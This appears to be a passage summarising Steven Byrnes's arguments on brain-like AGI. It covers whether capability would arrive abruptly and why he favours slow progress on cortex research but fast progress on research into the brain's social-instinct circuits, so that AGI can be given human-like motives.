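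The usual reply is that very profitable technologies rarely appear in one jump, because competitors normally find the easy improvements early and some bottleneck slows the rest. Byrnes agrees that jumps are rare, but he cannot think of a bottleneck that would hold back a brain-like system through hundreds of person-years of further work once it could already do impressive things. His failure to think of one is weak evidence that none exists, because the bottlenecks in earlier methods were also hard to foresee. Few people in 1989 could have known that recognizing photographs would take millions of times as much calculation as reading digits. George's view would gain support if a cortex-based system earned money in some industry for several years while staying well below human ability.

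The two kinds of neuroscience that Byrnes discusses also affect safety differently. Research on the cortex would mainly make AI more capable. Research on the hypothalamus and brainstem could show how people come to care about one another, which might help engineers give an AGI similar motives. An AGI can probably work without the circuits behind those motives, so a company in a hurry has little reason to wait for neuroscientists to explain them. If engineers recognize the learning algorithm in 2035 and need two more years to build the system, but neuroscientists don't explain the social instincts until 2045, powerful systems will exist for eight years before anyone can use that explanation to make them safer. Byrnes therefore wants a long delay for research on the cortex and a short one for research on the social instincts, which he studies himself.
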